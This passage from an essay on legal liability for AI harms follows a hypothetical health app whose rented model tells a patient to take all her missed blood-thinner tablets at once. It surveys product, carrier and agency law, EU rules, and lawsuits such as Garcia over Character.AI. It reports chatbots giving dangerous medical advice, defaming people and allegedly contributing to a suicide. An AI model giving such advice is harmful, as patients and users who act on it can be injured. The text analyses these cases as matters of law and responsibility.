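Wider access also means that more people will act on a model's mistakes. Suppose a firm of eight people sells a health advice app that runs on a model rented from a large provider. A woman who takes a blood thinner tells the app she has missed several days and asks what to do. It advises her to take all the missed tablets at once. She does, bleeds internally and spends a week in hospital. Her losses come to $200,000.

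Two real lawsuits resemble this case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine. In July, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over health advice that he says made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

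The woman could sue the firm, the provider or both. But the firm has $50,000 of insurance and almost nothing else, so she will recover most of her losses only if the provider has to pay. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the law classifies the model.

### The model as a carrier's service

If the provider is like a telephone company, the firm pays, not the provider. A telephone company carries its customers' words without choosing them. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), New York's highest court held that the company was not responsible when a customer used its equipment to play defamatory recordings to callers.

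The trouble with this comparison is that the model, rather than the firm or the woman, produced the advice about the tablets. A Munich court relied on a similar point in 2026, when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. Google's AI-generated search summaries had linked the publishers to scams. According to the technology news site Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results.

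Even real carriers and utilities are responsible for their own faults. The telephone rule protects the company only from liability for what customers say. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by one of its old transmission lines. A model that recommends dangerous doses is more like the faulty line than a slanderous phone call.

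Utilities do get some protection, mostly when the service stops. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant fell on dark stairs during New York's 1977 blackout. The power company had been grossly negligent, but the court held that it owed him nothing for the fall because the landlord, not the tenant, was its customer for the stair lighting. The judges worried about making one company liable to millions of people. A model provider could make the same argument if its service failed and users of the health adviser got no answer, but the argument is much weaker when the service works and gives a dangerous answer.

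### The model as a component

If the adviser is a product, the firm is strictly liable, which means it has to pay when a defect in the product injures someone, even if the firm was careful. The usual reason for this rule is that the firm, unlike the woman, chose the design, can test it, and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers through the price.

The model provider is then in the position of an airbag supplier. Under the rule that Florida and many other American states follow, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and the combination was dangerous.

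As with the clinic's leaflets, comparing the adviser with other apps that use the same model would help show whether the model was at fault. If the firm had instructed the model to answer every question with a definite figure and never to suggest calling a doctor, the adviser might be defective even though the model was fine. In practice, the model and the firm's instructions might both have contributed.

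A defect is harder to define. A charger that catches fire is plainly defective, but no one can build a model that never gives a bad answer, and pharmacists make mistakes too. A court could instead ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. One probably was here, because the firm could have used ordinary software to check every recommended dose against a drug database. Leaving out that check would look like a defect even if the model made very few errors.

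American courts also hesitate to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for what the book said. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The health adviser supplies words, as a book does, but it also resembles the charts because it takes a patient's details and returns an instruction for her to follow.

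### The adviser as an agent

When a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the job, his employer has to pay, even if it told him to drive carefully. The employer profits from the work and can choose, train and supervise the driver. If the adviser is an agent in this sense, the firm is its principal and owes the woman compensation. The model provider would be more like the school that taught the driver, which normally pays nothing.

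A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without relying on the law of agency. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

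The legal category of agent fits software badly. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, published in 2006, describes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it and says that it can't be an agent. Applying the category could even make the woman responsible for the software that injured her. If the adviser had ordered extra tablets from a pharmacy for her, the firm could say that the adviser was acting as *her* agent, and a principal usually answers for what her agent does.

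A driver can also be sued personally, but the adviser has no assets from which to pay damages. That could change if the law let software run a company. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. An injured patient might win her case against such a company but collect nothing, unless the law also required it to hold capital or insurance.

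### European law from December 9

Europe has mostly chosen the product approach. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It counts both software and electricity as products, so a supplier isn't exempt just because it provides infrastructure. Under the directive's recitals, software counts whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The directive treats internet access more leniently, because a product's maker can't control it.

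If the firm launched its adviser in Europe after that date, the woman could claim compensation without proving that the firm had been careless. She would have to show that the adviser was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this caused her injury. A line on the screen telling users to consult a doctor would not excuse an otherwise defective adviser. The firm could not escape liability by showing that the model had behaved unexpectedly, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

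The model provider would also be liable if its model was a defective component. It could avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the adviser's design or from instructions the firm gave the provider as its supplier. The standing instruction never to mention a doctor was part of the adviser's design, so it would be useful evidence for the provider.

Under the directive, if both companies are liable, the woman can claim her full $200,000 in losses from either, and no contract between the companies, or between her and either of them, can take that right away. In places where each defendant owes only its own share, if a court put 70 percent of the responsibility on the firm and 30 percent on the provider, she would get $60,000 from the provider and the firm's $50,000 of insurance, and go without the remaining $90,000.

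Contracts can still determine which company ultimately pays. The provider's terms may require the firm to reimburse it, and a firm of eight people has little power to negotiate. The directive lets small software suppliers agree with a larger manufacturer that it won't seek reimbursement from them, but that doesn't help here because the small firm is the buyer.

Few patients could find a defect inside a neural network, so a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence once the woman has made a plausible case. If they refuse, the court must presume a defect. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely for the court to presume it. The companies can try to rebut either presumption.

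The provider's best defence may be the rule that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that bad advice about tablets is also just information. The counterargument is that the newspaper printed one fixed text, while the adviser generates a new answer for each patient, and according to the directive's recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". This seems to me the better reading, but courts have yet to rule on it.

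The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, not money lost without any such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable if the agent hurt somebody, but not if it only made a bad purchase. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive against OpenAI either, because companies can't claim under it.

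Governments also have to put a directive into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, so a patient in Vienna may have to rely on older law for a while. Januschewsky, who builds apps, thinks the new liability rules matter more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does. He is probably right about the health firm, because a claim for one serious injury could bankrupt it.

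### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and tell the firms that build on it what the model can and can't do. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The health firm is responsible for the finished adviser. If the law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess an app like this one, the 2024 text classes it as high-risk, and the firm must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. A firm that retrains the model can also take on a model provider's duties, but only for its own changes. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set the usual threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which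 few small firms will come near.

This does not give the woman a right to compensation, but it can help her under the directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered. If the provider had kept quiet about the model's poor record on doses, that would matter under both sets of rules.

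The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. That left a gap for harms such as discrimination, which the product rules exclude. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, October 2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the case for a new proposal. Parliament is divided. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who compared AI to a phone charger, saying "we never call it innovative" if one explodes in your house. EPIC's drafters made the same comparison.

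### *Garcia* and the cases that followed

American law is less settled, and the best-known decision came early in a case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. She sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let nearly all of the claims proceed.

Conway treated the app as a product when considering Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but did not extend this to the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to the health adviser. The missing check against a drug database is a design fault, but the sentence about the tablets is arguably an idea, and the woman was injured because the missing check let that sentence through.

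The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model had begun at Google, and that Google had helped to integrate its technology and supplied the cloud computing the app needed. Conway noted that it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Garcia's side used the word "infrastructure" while arguing that the supplier should be liable. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her lawyer called it historic that Google could be liable "for supplying the digital infrastructure" behind the app. Google denied that it had created or managed the app or any part of it.

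Garcia also accused Google of knowingly assisting the app's maker. A company that sells the same routine service to everyone doesn't normally count, legally, as assisting a customer's wrongdoing. But according to the complaint, Google had tailored its services to this customer, and its own researchers had reported dangers in the model. A model provider that treats all startups alike, as a neutrality rule would require, may therefore face less risk of such liability than one that helps the health firm tune its adviser.

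Conway was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the facts and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the most important question, whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, is still open. If it does, most injury claims would probably fail. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so another judge could still hold that it is.

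The next rulings may come from California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm and deaths that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The court does not seem to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. If OpenAI persuaded it that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, as Character Technologies had argued about its app in *Garcia*, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. A related federal suit is going ahead separately, after a judge found in April that the state cases might not resolve it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

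Courts have also applied older law without deciding what a chatbot is. In July 2026 a Delaware judge relied on ordinary precedents in letting the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its chatbot Bard. Starbuck also alleges that Google built bias against him into the model, a claim he got from the chatbot itself. Claims Journal reports that the judge called this theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. EPIC's lawyers would presumably advise the judge to check Google's records before trusting the chatbot's account of them.

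### Section 230

Under Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts dangerous dosing advice on a health forum, the forum generally isn't liable for the resulting harm. A company loses this protection for material it created, even in part.

A model's answer looks much more like material the company helped to create than material supplied by someone else. While questioning lawyers at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates content goes beyond selecting what others have written and so falls outside the protection of Section 230, but this was not a ruling. The provider has a better argument for protection when a model quotes a web page word for word than when it works out a schedule for one patient's tablets.

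The health firm might also argue that the provider's model supplied the dangerous advice, so the provider is the "somebody else" and the firm is only the forum. This would be more convincing if the firm had passed the woman's question on unchanged. But the firm told the model to give definite figures and never mention a doctor, and that instruction helped shape the answer.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out that Conway's ruling did not address Section 230. Elsewhere, the protection has weakened. In cases about social media addiction, plaintiffs have had some success by suing over an app's design instead of the posts on it, though Meta expects to overturn one such ruling on appeal (Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*). On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal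 appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. A large model provider can afford several years of litigation, but the health firm might run out of money before it won.

### "The AI did it"

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule, enacted through a bill called AB 316, would apply to both the health firm and the model provider. The industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

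The law removes a defence without making anybody liable. The woman still has to prove that the adviser was defective or that somebody was careless. The defendants can still dispute what caused her injury, say they couldn't have foreseen it, or blame each other. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

If responsibility depends on what was foreseeable, a company can still say that nobody could have predicted an answer, which is almost the same as the old excuse that the AI acted by itself. But it now has to discuss what its staff tested, what errors they knew about and what they did in response. That would be uncomfortable for the health firm, since anyone who sells medical advice from a language model can foresee that some doses will be wrong.

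Federal hacking law may be heading the same way. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person does the "accessing". Techdirt notes that it is harder to say which person. It could be the user who set the task or the company that built the agent, and the answer will matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

### What a provider can see and change

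Most of these rules come back to knowledge and control, and companies in the chain have very different amounts of each.

| | Provider of a hosted model | Developer of a downloaded model | Firm that sells the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the standing instructions | Usually | No | Yes, it wrote them |
| See the conversation | Often, within the limits of contracts and privacy law | No | Usually |
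| Know whether the patient took the tablets | No | No | Only if somebody reports it |
| Correct the model | Yes, for every customer | Only by publishing a new version | Only if it runs its own copy |
| Add a check on doses | Yes, but without knowing each app's purpose as well | Only before release | Yes |
| Shut the adviser down | Yes, by closing the account | No | Yes |

Even a provider that hosts the model may see little of how customers use it. Some customers' contracts prevent the provider from storing or reading their traffic, and Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Defense Department used Claude.

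Checking every answer wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a provider's model gives 100 million answers about health in a month, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones would flag about a million answers, of which 99 would be dangerous. Staff would have to review roughly 10,000 flagged answers to find each dangerous one. It is much easier to ask the model a few thousand questions about common medicines before release and fix what it gets wrong. A provider's responsibility should therefore depend more on its testing than on whether it noticed a particular conversation.

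Specific warnings change this. If three other customers had told the provider in March that its model recommended doubling up on blood thinners, the provider would have had three months before the woman's injury in June to correct the model or warn the health firm, and doing nothing would be hard to defend.

In a court case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A person who hides his purpose is much harder for a provider to handle than a patient who asks an honest question about her tablets, because an error about the tablets is in the answer itself and shows up in testing.

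If a provider were liable only for problems it knew about, it would have a reason not to look for them. Courts usually avoid this by asking what a careful company would have found out. Under that standard, a provider with error reports from thousands of customers must find out more than a firm with one app.

### When the firm runs its own copy

Suppose the health firm had downloaded an open-weight model instead of renting one. The developer would never learn that the adviser existed, and couldn't correct or withdraw the firm's copy. But the developer could still have tested the model on questions about medicines before publishing it, so its lack of control after release excuses only what happened after release, not a failure to run those tests.

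The EU directive follows this pattern. A manufacturer that can still update its software, as the provider of a hosted model can, remains responsible for defects that appear later, including those that a missing safety update leaves in place. Once a firm has its own copy of a model, it has most of the control, and the law can treat it as the manufacturer if it retrains the model so heavily that it creates a new danger.

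The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and leaves liability with any company that builds it into a product. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, probably qualifies. Models from companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek are less clear cases, because these companies may give away the weights partly to win paying customers. Courts will also have to decide whether a model counts as open-source if its developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

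An exemption makes sense for a university that earns nothing from a download and can't control how the model is used. But it would leave the woman with only the health firm to sue, and the firm has $50,000. Her injury would be the same, but she would be much less likely to be compensated, because of a technical choice she knew nothing about. Requiring anyone who sells a health adviser to carry enough insurance would protect her whichever model the firm used.
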